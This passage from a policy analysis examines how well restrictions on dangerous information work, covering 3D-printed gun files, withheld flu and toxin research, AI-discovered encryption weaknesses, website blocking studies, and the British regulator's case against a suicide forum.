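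The US State Department then told the group to take the files down while it decided whether posting them amounted to exporting weapons data without a licence. The group complied, but users had already copied the files to file-sharing sites, some of them abroad. Some of the 100,000 downloads were presumably repeats, or went to people who never looked at the files again, but with that many copies, only a few people had to share theirs for the files to stay available.

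The legal dispute lasted eight years. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the government was restricting its speech, and in 2016 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The majority reasoned that if the group posted more files and then lost, those files would stay online essentially forever. This is a sensible argument for withholding unpublished files, but it gives little reason to suppress the ones already in circulation.

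In 2018 the Trump administration settled with the group and agreed to let it publish. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release on 31 July, the day before it was officially due. The group had already put files back up several days earlier. The government later moved control of most such files to the Commerce Department, though a court challenge delayed the transfer until 2021. The department's rules still require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly online. By 2021 hobbyists had designed and shared other printable guns, which made the original files much less important.

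The restriction clearly failed to make the files unavailable. It may have reduced their spread, since a well-publicised American website is easier to find and trust than an anonymous copy elsewhere, and a casual seeker might have stopped at a dead link. But the demand also brought the files heavy news coverage, and there is no good way to tell which effect was larger.

### Two flu papers and a toxin

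In biology, very few people may know a dangerous result at first. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both journals to print the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

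When the board tried to withhold the data, other virologists already knew that the result was possible, because Fouchier had described it at a conference in Malta that September. Two teams had also succeeded at about the same time, which suggests that more could have followed. But only the authors, editors, reviewers and officials who had seen the manuscripts had the details, and in that respect the restriction started from a much better position than the State Department's in 2013.

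The plan to withhold details of the two H5N1 papers from the public ran into trouble because many people had a good reason to see them. Health laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks wanted to know which changes to look for in wild viruses. The full papers were supposed to go to those who needed them, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for keeping the papers from spreading further. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, made up largely of flu researchers, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board reversed its position in March after reviewing revised versions, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. It gave weight to the benefits for surveillance, and Fouchier had clarified that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. Both papers were published by the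 end of June.

The Dutch government tried export control, telling Fouchier that he needed a licence even to send his revised manuscript to *Science* in the United States. He threatened to go ahead without one, then applied under protest and received it in April 2012. His employer challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch court upheld it in 2013, but in 2015 an appeal court set that judgment aside without settling the main question, because the employer already had the licence and no longer had a stake in the outcome. Export law can therefore apply to a manuscript before publication, at least in the Netherlands, but in this case it delayed the paper by a matter of weeks.

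In 2013 two researchers at the California Department of Public Health faced a simpler problem. They had found what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick infant, and believed that no existing antitoxin would work against it. They published the discovery but withheld the genetic sequence until a treatment was available. Only their laboratory had identified the strain, and nobody could have deduced the sequence from the published description, so an outsider would have had to find the same bacterium in nature. Health laboratories also needed the sequence less urgently than the flu data, so there was less pressure to release it.

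Other laboratories later found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, and the sequence became public. We can't say that withholding the sequence averted a harm, because there was much less danger than the researchers had supposed. Secrecy also made their error harder to catch, since other scientists needed the strain or its sequence to check the claim. Still, the researchers kept the sequence back while the question was open, and they had said what would justify releasing it, whereas the end point was less clear for the flu papers and the gun files.

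### Weaknesses that AI found in encryption

Encryption has a similar end point, because a weakness matters much less once people have replaced the affected systems. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and both companies told the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that private talks had been going on since the summer and that Google was also involved to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

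AI companies' discoveries affecting some encryption in current use stayed secret for months. On 2 December, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced the discoveries and said they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist quantum computers and also lacks the newly found weaknesses. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They said they were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

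As with the flu papers, the details are secret but the idea is public. Officials could hardly avoid revealing it, since nobody replaces working systems at great expense without being given a reason. But a rival laboratory now knows there is something to find, and may get further hints from what companies do next. For example, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from one particular encryption standard, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. More people also now know something about the secret work. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said publicly that outsiders had briefed his firm, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

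The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award in 2012, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that an adversary might find anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their statement and added that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies have an interest in continuing their work, but the argument still has to be judged on its merits.

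The best evidence for Goldwasser's argument is that two companies separately found weaknesses within a short period. In the formula above, this suggests a fairly high d for any group with similar models. It is weaker evidence about the size of m, because both companies had unusually capable unreleased models and a lot of computing power. The argument also doesn't fully address the concern about theft. A pause wouldn't stop a foreign laboratory from making its own discovery, but it would leave fewer new findings for a spy to steal.

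It is unclear how far the companies have paused. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had. AFP (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, wrote that the joint statement appeared to confirm that testing continued. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, summarised a Reuters report that all three had stopped at the agency's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The same report described proposals to require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do with AI in this area, and give the NSA the first look at important findings. Those measures would reduce the number of holders of this knowledge, but only where American rules apply.

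Even if Goldwasser is right that others will find the weaknesses, withholding them is still worthwhile because it buys time. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, while officials in the United States and elsewhere have been aiming for 2031. Keeping the weaknesses secret for one year would therefore protect the quickest organisations but leave many others exposed. It would not fully protect old messages either. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later, and new encryption will not protect copies that have already been made.

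Anthropic handled a separate discovery in the opposite way. On 30 November it published papers on lattice cryptography, a basis for some post-quantum encryption, after showing drafts to outside cryptographers and the government. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the main attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, so publication let other researchers check the work at almost no risk. But the few weeks of secrecy beforehand fed rumours of a much more serious break. A person who said he had been briefed posted a scrambled version of one paper's title, and others had unscrambled it by the next morning. One critic whom thezvi quotes blamed the secrecy for unnecessary panic.

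### Restricting biological data from the start

These restrictions all applied to results that somebody already had, but some biologists now want to decide who may see certain data before anyone collects it. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for restricting the riskiest data on infectious diseases, much as hospitals protect health records. Most biological data would stay open, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. The restrictions would cover a narrow range, such as datasets that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or how well it evades immunity. An AI model trained on enough of this data might help someone design a more dangerous virus.

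One objection to withholding biological data is that much of it is already public. Some developers have excluded virology data from training, but if the data remain online, someone else can further train an open model on them. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the framework, says that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post them where people can download them anonymously. Logging each download would make the data harder to obtain and give investigators somewhere to start, but it would not affect copies that people have already saved.

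Restricting access could still help because the most useful data may not exist yet. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report from August 2026, wants governments to fund large projects to produce the data that medicine needs, with tiered access that lets approved scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, she notes that drug companies already keep much of their data private, and is more concerned about open data and tools from universities and research institutes. Timing matters because the White House launched the Genesis Mission in late 2025 to train AI on very large scientific datasets, and an access rule is much easier to introduce before data is released than after.

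Restricting new data would achieve little if a model can learn most of what matters from sequences that are already public, but it could matter a great deal if dangerous capabilities require large, careful new measurements, because outsiders would have to repeat expensive laboratory work instead of copying a file. Nobody can yet say with confidence which datasets fall into which group. Pannu complains that there is no expert-backed guidance, so developers make their best guess.

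Tiered access also needs an institution that can decide who counts as a legitimate researcher in dozens of countries, quickly enough not to delay their work. No such institution existed in 2012. Guerra's plan would give it a manageable task at first, when few people hold the data. The task would become harder with every laboratory it approved, because each additional scientist who can download the dataset is another possible source of a leak.

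## How much access do ISP blocking and search delisting prevent?

ISP blocking and search delisting leave a document online, so their effect depends on how people respond. Researchers have measured these responses best for pirated films and pornography, because millions of people look for both and tracking companies record which sites they visit.

### What a provider can see and block

When someone opens a web page, the browser gets the site's numerical address from a lookup service. Most people use their internet provider's lookup service by default, and the provider can make it withhold the address or return a false one. Khattak (2017), in *Characterization of Internet censorship from multiple perspectives*, found that the lookup service of a provider in Pakistan returned an address owned by the provider when customers tried to visit a blocked site. Lookup services run by other companies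 still returned the correct address, so the block did not affect customers who used them.

Blocking a domain name is easy, but it cuts off everything under that name. In Italy, rightholders report sites to an automated system called Piracy Shield, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. In October 2024 the system blocked a domain name that Google Drive uses for downloads, and for several hours people in Italy could not download their own files.

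Next, the browser contacts the numerical address. A provider can discard all traffic to that address, whichever lookup service supplied it. But a site can escape by moving to a new address, and many unrelated sites often share one. Since February 2025, Spanish providers have blocked addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers pages for millions of websites, during football matches. Spain's football league obtained the court order for these blocks to stop pirate streams. Unrelated businesses that share an address with a pirate site have lost their Spanish visitors during matches. In March 2025, a Barcelona court refused Cloudflare's request to annul the order.

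Most sites now encrypt their connections, but the browser usually sends the site's name unencrypted just before encryption starts, so that a server hosting many sites can return the right one. A provider that inspects traffic can read the name and cut the connection, which can block a pirate site without blocking other sites at the same address. This method requires more equipment than the other two, though, and it fails when the browser and the site both use a newer standard that encrypts the name too.

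On an encrypted site, even a provider that can read the site's name can't see which page a visitor wants, so it has to block the whole site or nothing. *Internet Censorship in Pakistan*, a 2017 report by the censorship-measurement project OONI, found providers blocking individual pages on the unencrypted versions of sites. In 2012 Pakistan blocked all of YouTube because of one anti-Islamic film. A provider faces the same all-or-nothing choice when a single dangerous post appears on a large forum or file-sharing service.

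A VPN gets past all three kinds of block because the ISP sees only a connection to the VPN. A mirror site with a new domain name and IP address stays reachable until someone adds it to the blocklist. Blocks are therefore easy to get around in principle, so the useful evidence is on how many people do it.

### One piracy site, then 19, then 53

British courts ordered blocks on piracy sites in three waves, which lets researchers compare a narrow block with broader ones. The orders covered six internet providers with about 98 per cent of the market. In 2012 the providers had to block the Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They had to block 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

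*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) uses data on all three waves from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. The 2014 data are monthly records on 24,620 British users, from three months before the blocks to three months after. For the two earlier waves, the company released only averages for ten groups of users.

The blocks reached almost everyone in the country at once, so the researchers had no untouched group to compare with. Instead they compared people who had used the sites a lot with people who had used them little or not at all. In simplified form, their model for 2014 was

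log(expected visits) = u + c × After + β × T × After

Here u is a person's usual level of visits to some type of site, such as paid streaming services. After is 0 before the block and 1 afterwards, so c captures changes that affected everyone, such as seasonal ones. T is the person's monthly visits, before the block, to the sites that the providers later blocked. If the block changed people's behaviour, those with a high T should have changed the most, and β measures how much the change increased with T. For paid streaming in 2014, β was 0.0104, so each extra monthly visit to the blocked sites beforehand went with about 1 per cent more visits to paid services afterwards.

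| Wave | Visits to the blocked sites | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, 1 site | Down 80–95% | Torrent sites up | Up | No lasting change |
| 2013, 19 sites | Down 80–90% | File-hosting sites down, torrent sites not down | Up | Up 8% |
| 2014, 53 sites | Down 88% | Down, by an uncertain amount | No clear change | Up 7–12% |

The ranges for 2012 and 2013 cover the different groups of users, and the streaming figures are for people who had used the blocked sites. Torrent sites help users exchange files with each other, while file-hosting sites store the films themselves.

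An earlier working paper, *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016), gave a slightly larger figure for 2014. In its panel of 58,809 people, visits to the 53 sites fell by 88 per cent (rounded to 90 in the paper), from 86,735 in the three months before the blocks to 10,474 in the three months after. The paper found no increase in use of unblocked piracy sites and estimated that total piracy fell by 22 per cent among people who had used the blocked ones.

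All three waves cut visits to the blocked sites by a similar proportion. The difference was in where people went next, and the likeliest reason is the number of good alternatives still open. Suppose a viewer knows n reliable piracy sites, and providers have blocked a share f of all such sites. If the ones he knows are a random sample, the chance that he has lost all of them is roughly

f^n

If a viewer knows three sites, blocking 30 per cent of all sites cuts off all three only 3 per cent of the time, while blocking 90 per cent does so 73 per cent of the time. A viewer who loses all three must either spend time looking for a new site, with some risk of picking up malicious software, or pay for a legal service.

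The 2013 results suggest that this effort, more than fear of being caught, put people off. Fear should have reduced visits to every kind of piracy site, but visits fell at file-hosting sites and not at torrent sites. Many viewers had found files on the hosting sites through separate sites that collected links, and the providers had blocked some of the popular ones.

Evidence from the Netherlands matches the British result for a single site. In *Baywatch*, Poort, Leenheer and colleagues studied a Dutch block on the Pirate Bay with a consumer survey and by monitoring a file-sharing network. A small group downloaded less from illegal sources or said they had stopped, but the share of the Dutch population downloading from those sources did not change. The number of remaining sites explains at least part of the disagreement between this study and the later British ones. Netflix may also have contributed,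 because it only reached Britain in January 2012. Viewers who lost their piracy sites in 2013 and 2014 therefore had a better legal alternative than those who lost the Pirate Bay, and three waves are too few to separate the two causes.

In 2014 the 122 heaviest users of the blocked sites cut their average monthly visits to unblocked piracy sites from 179 to 62, but some of this drop may not be due to the block. The researchers selected these people for how often they had visited piracy sites before the block, and people who have just had an unusually busy few months tend to visit less afterwards anyway. Visits had also begun to fall before the block, and Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of this effect. The selection problem is less of a concern for the increase in paid streaming, since they did not sort people by how much they streamed.

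After the 2012 block, the heaviest users of the Pirate Bay made about 220 fewer visits to it each month but only about 22 more to other torrent sites. They may have downloaded more on each visit or used copies of the Pirate Bay that the tracking company did not count, so visits alone can't show how much piracy the block prevented.

The research came from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' trade body, which supports blocking. The researchers say they worked without outside oversight. They also published a finding unwelcome to the industry, that blocking the best-known piracy site produced no lasting increase in legal viewing. A more practical limitation is that they followed each wave for only three months, so they could not see whether people eventually found and learned to trust new sites.

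### What Pakistanis did without YouTube

The British studies compared different numbers of blocked sites, but the effect of blocking also depends on how replaceable a site is. Khattak compared two kinds of material at a single Pakistani provider, using six recordings of its traffic made between October 2011 and August 2013. During that time Pakistan blocked a long list of pornographic sites and later YouTube.

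The list of blocked pornographic sites covered about 8 per cent of the 1,313 that customers had used before the block, and the authorities seldom updated it. On average, 70 per cent of users who saw a page announcing the block were on another pornographic site within five minutes. Few tried to get round the block, presumably because they had no need to. Even so, pornography's share of unencrypted household web traffic fell from an average of 8.4 per cent to 3.7 per cent. Some people may therefore have given up, although there were too few recordings to rule out ordinary day-to-day variation.

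YouTube had no equivalent, and before the block it received about 98 per cent of direct requests to the four main video platforms. On the day of the block, only 7 per cent of the users who saw a blocking page watched something on a rival platform within five minutes. Encrypted traffic rose from about 6 to more than 30 per cent of the total, which suggests that many customers had turned to VPNs and similar tools. In a survey, 57 per cent of respondents said they used such software to reach YouTube. Others went to a Pakistani site that served its own copies of YouTube's videos. Eleven months later, that site supplied more than half of the video traffic that Khattak could still see.

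So people moved to similar sites when those remained open, and many got round the block when nothing similar existed. General instructions that dozens of sites repeat are more like the pornography. A forum whose members answer questions and encourage one another is more like YouTube because it is harder to replace. Blocking it can therefore achieve more, but its regular users also have more reason to learn how to get round the block.

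Khattak could not see inside encrypted connections, so the size of the move to VPNs is inferred from total traffic and the survey. The block also raised the provider's costs. Google had supplied Pakistani providers with free equipment that stored popular YouTube videos locally. Once customers switched to other platforms or encrypted connections, the equipment was useless and the provider had to buy more international capacity.

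### When people do not want what the filter hides

A filter can appear very effective when few people want the material it blocks. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in Beijing for *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They drew on a sample of about 1,800 university students and gave some of them 18 months' free use of a tool that reached blocked foreign sites. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

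Something besides cost and inconvenience was therefore keeping these students from foreign news. Chen and Yang also temporarily paid some students for correct answers to quiz questions about stories in a blocked newspaper. Those students' political views changed, and they kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, which suggests that they had previously underestimated its value.

This makes it harder to estimate what a block achieves. If a government lifted a block and visits hardly rose, the block might have been easy to get round, or people might not have been interested. Interest could also rise later, because anything that showed people the material was worth having could have the same effect as the quiz.

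A sudden block can also create interest, as China's block on Instagram did in 2014. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used records of individual users' activity before and after the block. They estimate that millions of people got VPNs, and stress that most had shown no previous interest in politics.

Habit can explain why the two Chinese studies found different results. The students had grown up without foreign news and did not miss it, while the Instagram users lost something they used every day. A block is therefore most likely to work when authorities impose it before a site has many regular users, and when it covers nothing popular. If a government blocks a large, popular platform to suppress a few dangerous posts, people may learn how to get around the block and so gain access to worse material too.

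### Age checks on American pornography sites

VPNs have become easier to use since the British and Chinese events, so newer evidence is valuable. Since 2023, laws in 25 American states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. In most of these states, Pornhub, the largest site, chose instead to use a geoblock, turning away all visitors who appeared to be there. Unlike an ISP block, a geoblock depends on the site's cooperation, but users can respond in the same ways. The next two largest sites ignored the laws.

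Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable method after seeing the results. They used Google's data on how often people in each state searched for particular terms. For comparison they built a "synthetic" version of each state, a weighted mix of states without such a law whose earlier searches had followed a similar course. Three months after the laws passed, they found these differences:

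| Searches for | Change |
|---|---|
| The main complying site | −51% |
| The main non-complying site | +48.1% |
| VPN services | +23.6% |

They repeated the analysis under many other reasonable assumptions and got similar results. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, used the same kind of data and reported that VPN searches jumped 47 per cent in the first week and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

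Each percentage in the table is measured from its own baseline, so the rise at one site does not cancel the fall at the other. People who search for a VPN may not go on to use one. Google's data also group searches by apparent location, so someone who searches through a VPN may count towards a different state or country.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) is a panel study that avoids most of these problems. It followed the browsing of about 550,000 Americans on devices with a known home location, so a VPN did not hide which state a person lived in. Of every 100 hours that people used to spend on the 25 largest pornography sites, about 50 were on sites that ignored the law, and these did not change. Another 30 continued on sites that had restricted access, and the researchers attribute nearly all of this to VPNs. About 10 moved from complying sites to non-complying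 ones, and only the last 10 stopped.

Time spent on Pornhub fell by 54 per cent, close to the 51 per cent fall in searches that Lang and colleagues measured, but the laws cut overall viewing by only about a tenth. Judging any block by the blocked site's lost visitors can mislead in the same way.

The American and British results differ greatly in how many people got round the restriction. In Britain, visits to the 53 sites fell by 88 per cent. In the United States, people kept up about three-fifths of the time they had spent on complying sites. VPNs were more familiar by 2023, and Pornhub's visitors had lost something that was still legal for adults and read on the screen that the law was to blame. British viewers had Netflix as an alternative. The British figures from a decade ago may therefore overstate how well a block would work today, at least where the material has a large and regular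 audience.

Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from time spent on sites that should have been inaccessible, and they could not see private browsing. The panel had no under-18s, whom the laws were meant to protect, and the indirect evidence about them is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without.

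### What changes when search results change

Search delisting should mostly affect newcomers, who do not yet know where the material is. *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* (Sivan, Smith and Telang, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on films in which people chose legal copies more often when pirate links appeared lower in the results, even if the links were not removed entirely.

The best-known evidence on illegal material concerns images of child sexual abuse. In 2013 Google and Microsoft removed such material from their search indexes, filtered the results of related searches and began to show warnings. Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, used the companies' statistics to track searches for 72 English terms closely associated with the material. These searches fell by 67 per cent over about a year. There was no comparable fall on a large foreign search engine that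 had not made similar changes, so a general loss of interest is an unlikely explanation.

Steel counted searches, however, not how many people obtained the images. Some people who stopped searching may have moved to other services or private exchanges, which these statistics do not cover, and others may have switched to terms not on the list. Steel had to draw up a new list for the study because some terms from 2009 had fallen out of use for unrelated reasons.

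The timing also leaves some doubt about the cause. According to The Independent, Steel dated the start of the fall to July 2013, when the British prime minister publicly demanded action from the search companies. The companies didn't announce their main changes until November. Steel places the first technical controls in the middle of the year, so these may have had an early effect. But the news coverage alone could have frightened people who had believed nobody was watching.

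Google has since tested the wording of its warning. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared an older message, which mainly told people how to report the material, with a new one that stressed the consequences of searching for it and offered confidential help. Compared with the old message, the new one reduced further searches of this kind in the same session by 3.8 percentage points. About 7 in 1,000 people who saw the new message clicked through to a source of help. Several of the researchers work for Google, and they used its internal records.

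The 3.8-point difference is small, but it measures only the benefit of better wording, because the comparison group also saw a warning. The study can't show how much better any warning is than none, or what people did after the session ended. Before the change, Google displayed its warning about 20 million times a month. Some of those searches came from people following the news or seeking help, but at that volume, demand was probably still large more than a decade after the companies changed their results.

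Search companies also have to decide which searches to treat as dangerous. The Conversation's *Blocks just move child porn under the counter* pointed out that a filter which misses less illegal material will catch more lawful searches, and vice versa. A warning is a useful compromise because showing one by mistake does little harm to an innocent person. Companies can also be strict about child abuse images because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to view them, whereas many people have lawful reasons to look up poisons, explosives or viruses.

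### From films to weapons and suicide

Film piracy is a favourable case for blocking because viewers have a good legal substitute. No harmless substitute would satisfy someone who wants to make a weapon, so if he can't open one site, he will look for the same information elsewhere. The results for unblocked sites are therefore more relevant here than the rise in paid streaming, and they suggest that blocking one of many similar sources does very little.

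People also return to film sites regularly, so they face a small inconvenience each time. A person who wants a set of instructions may need to reach them only once, and can then save a copy. After the 2014 blocks, the British sites still received 12 per cent of their earlier visits. If a page of dangerous instructions kept the same share of its visits, everyone determined to get the instructions might still do so.

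The people in these studies were mostly casual seekers. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018), in a draft of the British study, reported that the blocks affected moderate users more than heavy pirates or people who already relied on legal services. Someone planning an attack is presumably more persistent than a heavy pirate. A sample of 24,620 people, or even 550,000, probably contains no one like that, so the panels don't show how such a person behaves. The studies support a fairly high b for casual seekers, at least when a block covers most of the good sources, but they provide almost no evidence about b for attackers.

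Blocking or delisting might still keep some dangerous people from getting started. A teenager with violent fantasies may begin as a casual seeker, and if his first few searches find nothing, he may lose interest before he learns where to look. Delisting is better suited to this than blocking because it works before he has found a site. But no study here followed people long enough to detect this effect, and the benefit would be smaller if an AI model answered the same question.

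The findings probably apply better to people looking for ways to end their lives, for whom even a short delay can matter. A search company can also use the interruption to offer help, and Google already shows special messages for searches about suicide. The evidence is indirect, because these studies measured visits and searches, not deaths, and someone in acute distress may behave differently from someone looking for a film.

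The British results also suggest that blocking a single suicide forum might send many visitors to similar sites, which could be better or worse for them. Blocking the forum together with its mirrors and closest equivalents, and removing them all from search results, would leave a person in crisis fewer such sites to find. But someone would have to keep the list up to date, which the Pakistani authorities largely failed to do.

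## What happens when removed material is hosted in another country?

If companies in Britain or Germany refuse to host a suicide forum or a collection of weapons manuals, the owner can move it to a server in a country that permits it, and readers everywhere can still open it. A government that objects can then pressure the companies that keep the site running, get the owner to block its residents, or demand the material's removal worldwide.

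### The companies a website depends on

Few websites run entirely on their owner's equipment. Most depend on several companies, which may be in different countries.

| Company | What it does | What happens if it drops the site |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | Registers the site's name | The name may stop working, but the files stay on the server |
| Host | Runs the server that holds the files | The site goes offline until the owner loads a copy elsewhere |
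| Traffic-protection service | Screens out floods of junk requests | The site stays up, but attackers can easily overwhelm it |
| Payment firm | Handles donations and subscriptions | The owner loses income and may struggle to pay the others |

An owner with a backup can load it onto a new host fairly quickly. If a registrar drops the site, the owner can usually transfer the domain name to another registrar. Otherwise, the owner has to choose a new name and tell readers about it. Protection from attacks that flood a site with traffic is harder to replace because few companies can absorb a large attack. Card payments are hard to replace too, but a site with low costs can survive without much income.

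*Team America*, an article by the American free-speech group FIRE, describes an Icelandic host that carried a searchable copy of a leaked database naming more than 40,000 employees of the US Department of Homeland Security. In October 2026, a contractor working for the department asked the host to take it down. The host refused, pointing out that it did not operate in the United States. A British registrar then cut off the site's domain name, but the site came back with a different registrar.

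Some hosts ignore almost every complaint and attract customers for that reason. Investigators call them "bulletproof", but they still need premises, electricity and network connections, so they survive only if the local police leave them alone. In 2019, German police raided one in a former military bunker. A court later convicted eight people of running it as a criminal organisation but acquitted them of aiding the many crimes customers committed through its servers. Hosts can last much longer in countries where the police take no interest in them.

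Governments can do more against a foreign host when it relies on a hard-to-replace company subject to their laws. In the summer of 2026 the United States designated Autistici/Inventati, an Italian provider to left-wing groups, as a terrorist organisation, alleging that violent extremists relied on its services. The American organisation that manages .org domain names could no longer deal with it, and PayPal suspended its account. Amsterdam police seized one of its servers. According to FIRE, the provider could no longer function, and some 1,500 websites, 10,000 blogs and 16,000 mailboxes disappeared, many belonging to people nobody had accused of a crime.

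### The British suicide forum

Britain has had less success against an American suicide forum that carries guides to methods alongside posts encouraging people to use them. Encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime in Britain, and the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services available there to act against such material, even if they operate from abroad. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, made the forum its first investigation under the Act but does not name it. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) covers the case from its opening on 9 April 2025.

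On 1 July 2025 the forum introduced a geoblock against visitors from Britain. At first, its landing page promoted ways round the block, but the provider removed this text after Ofcom intervened. In October Ofcom said that the geoblock had made people in Britain less likely to encounter illegal material, and that it might reconsider the case's priority.

Three weeks later the charity Samaritans reported a mirror of the forum that opened normally in Britain. *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) explains that the provider had geoblocked two of the forum's addresses and left a third open. The mirror went offline within two days of the report, but registered British members could still log in without a VPN.

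Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 on 13 May 2026. It also told the provider to assess the risks to British users, remove illegal posts quickly and set up a proper complaints system by 28 May. In case the provider did not comply, Ofcom began preparing to ask a court to make ISPs block the forum. The provider closed the remaining login route instead. On 20 July Ofcom (2026) announced that the vast majority of British users could not reach the forum without a VPN, and that it had exhausted its legal routes under the Act. The provider had not paid the fine, which was due on 12 June.

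In October 2025, Computer Weekly's *Bereaved families call for public inquiry over suicide forum* reported that the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, had counted at least 133 British deaths linked to the forum over five years. By July 2026 the charity had raised its count to 164. Several coroners have also cited the forum in reports on people's deaths. We can't tell from these figures how many of those people would have lived if they had never found the site, but it is hard to dismiss the forum as a minor source.

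### Why a working geoblock prevented an ISP block

Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site only if the site poses a significant risk to people in Britain and its operator is still breaking the Act. The Act covers a foreign service only as far as it operates in Britain or affects British users. After the forum blocked British users, Ofcom could find no further change that would materially reduce access from Britain without affecting users elsewhere, so it had no continuing breach to take to court.

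The provider had not paid its fine, but failure to pay is not enough for a blocking order. Ofcom also considered seeking a conditional order that would take effect automatically if the provider lifted its geoblock, but the Act does not allow one.

An ISP block might not have stopped many more people while the geoblock was working, because people can get round both with a VPN. The advantage of an ISP block is that the forum's provider can't switch it off. This provider promoted ways round its own block, left a mirror open for at least part of the following months, and let registered members in for more than ten months. Those members had already joined the community and may have been at greater risk than newcomers. But an ISP block would not have stopped people from reaching the unlisted mirror either.

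Ofcom has not said how many British users reach the forum through a VPN. Regular members may be as willing to use one as visitors to American pornography sites were, but someone in distress who finds the forum through a search is less likely to have one ready. Major search engines have removed links to the forum, and Ofcom has told internet providers that its rules on equal treatment of traffic allow them to add suicide material to their content filters. These steps may matter more for newcomers than an ISP block.

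The families and charities saw the July announcement as a failure. According to LBC's *Ofcom will take no further legal action against suicide forum*, Samaritans said it raised serious questions about whether the Act was fit for purpose. Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, complained that Ofcom had taken 468 days to decide not to seek a block. David Parfett, of a group of bereaved families and survivors, said people were still dying after finding information about methods online. Samaritans had warned in May that restricting one site would leave the wider threat in place. LBC had found that the forum's community had spread to a Minecraft server.

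On 17 September the families asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a public inquiry. In a reply reported in LBC's *Bereaved families urge Burnham to order inquiry into ‘suicide grooming’ forum*, the government credited Ofcom with making the forum block British users but did not promise an inquiry. The article also mentions Kenneth Law, a Canadian whose products the campaigners link to 112 British deaths. In May he pleaded guilty in Ontario to 14 counts of aiding suicide, none involving a British victim. The government says it is also trying to intercept harmful substances at the border, which could protect someone who has already read the forum.

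Ofcom and the government are considering whether to strengthen Ofcom's blocking powers. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) quotes evidence to a House of Lords committee in which Ofcom said on 9 November that its review was still to be published. Nearly four months earlier, Ofcom had told the families that it could do nothing more.

Ofcom accepts geoblocks as a way for foreign sites to comply, and it closed investigations into four file-sharing services after they blocked British visitors. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* reported that by September 2026, two more sites dedicated to suicide content had blocked British visitors after Ofcom staff contacted them, without a formal investigation. This takes little time or money, but it leaves the material online for everyone outside Britain.

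### Forcing Kiwi Farms offline

A site has more trouble staying online when many of the companies it depends on drop it at once. The best-measured example is Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members track and harass people. Some of their targets have killed themselves. In *No Easy Way Out* (2023), Vu, Hutchings and Anderson studied a 2022 campaign to shut the forum down, using a nearly ten-year record of 10.1 million public posts from about 59,000 active users.

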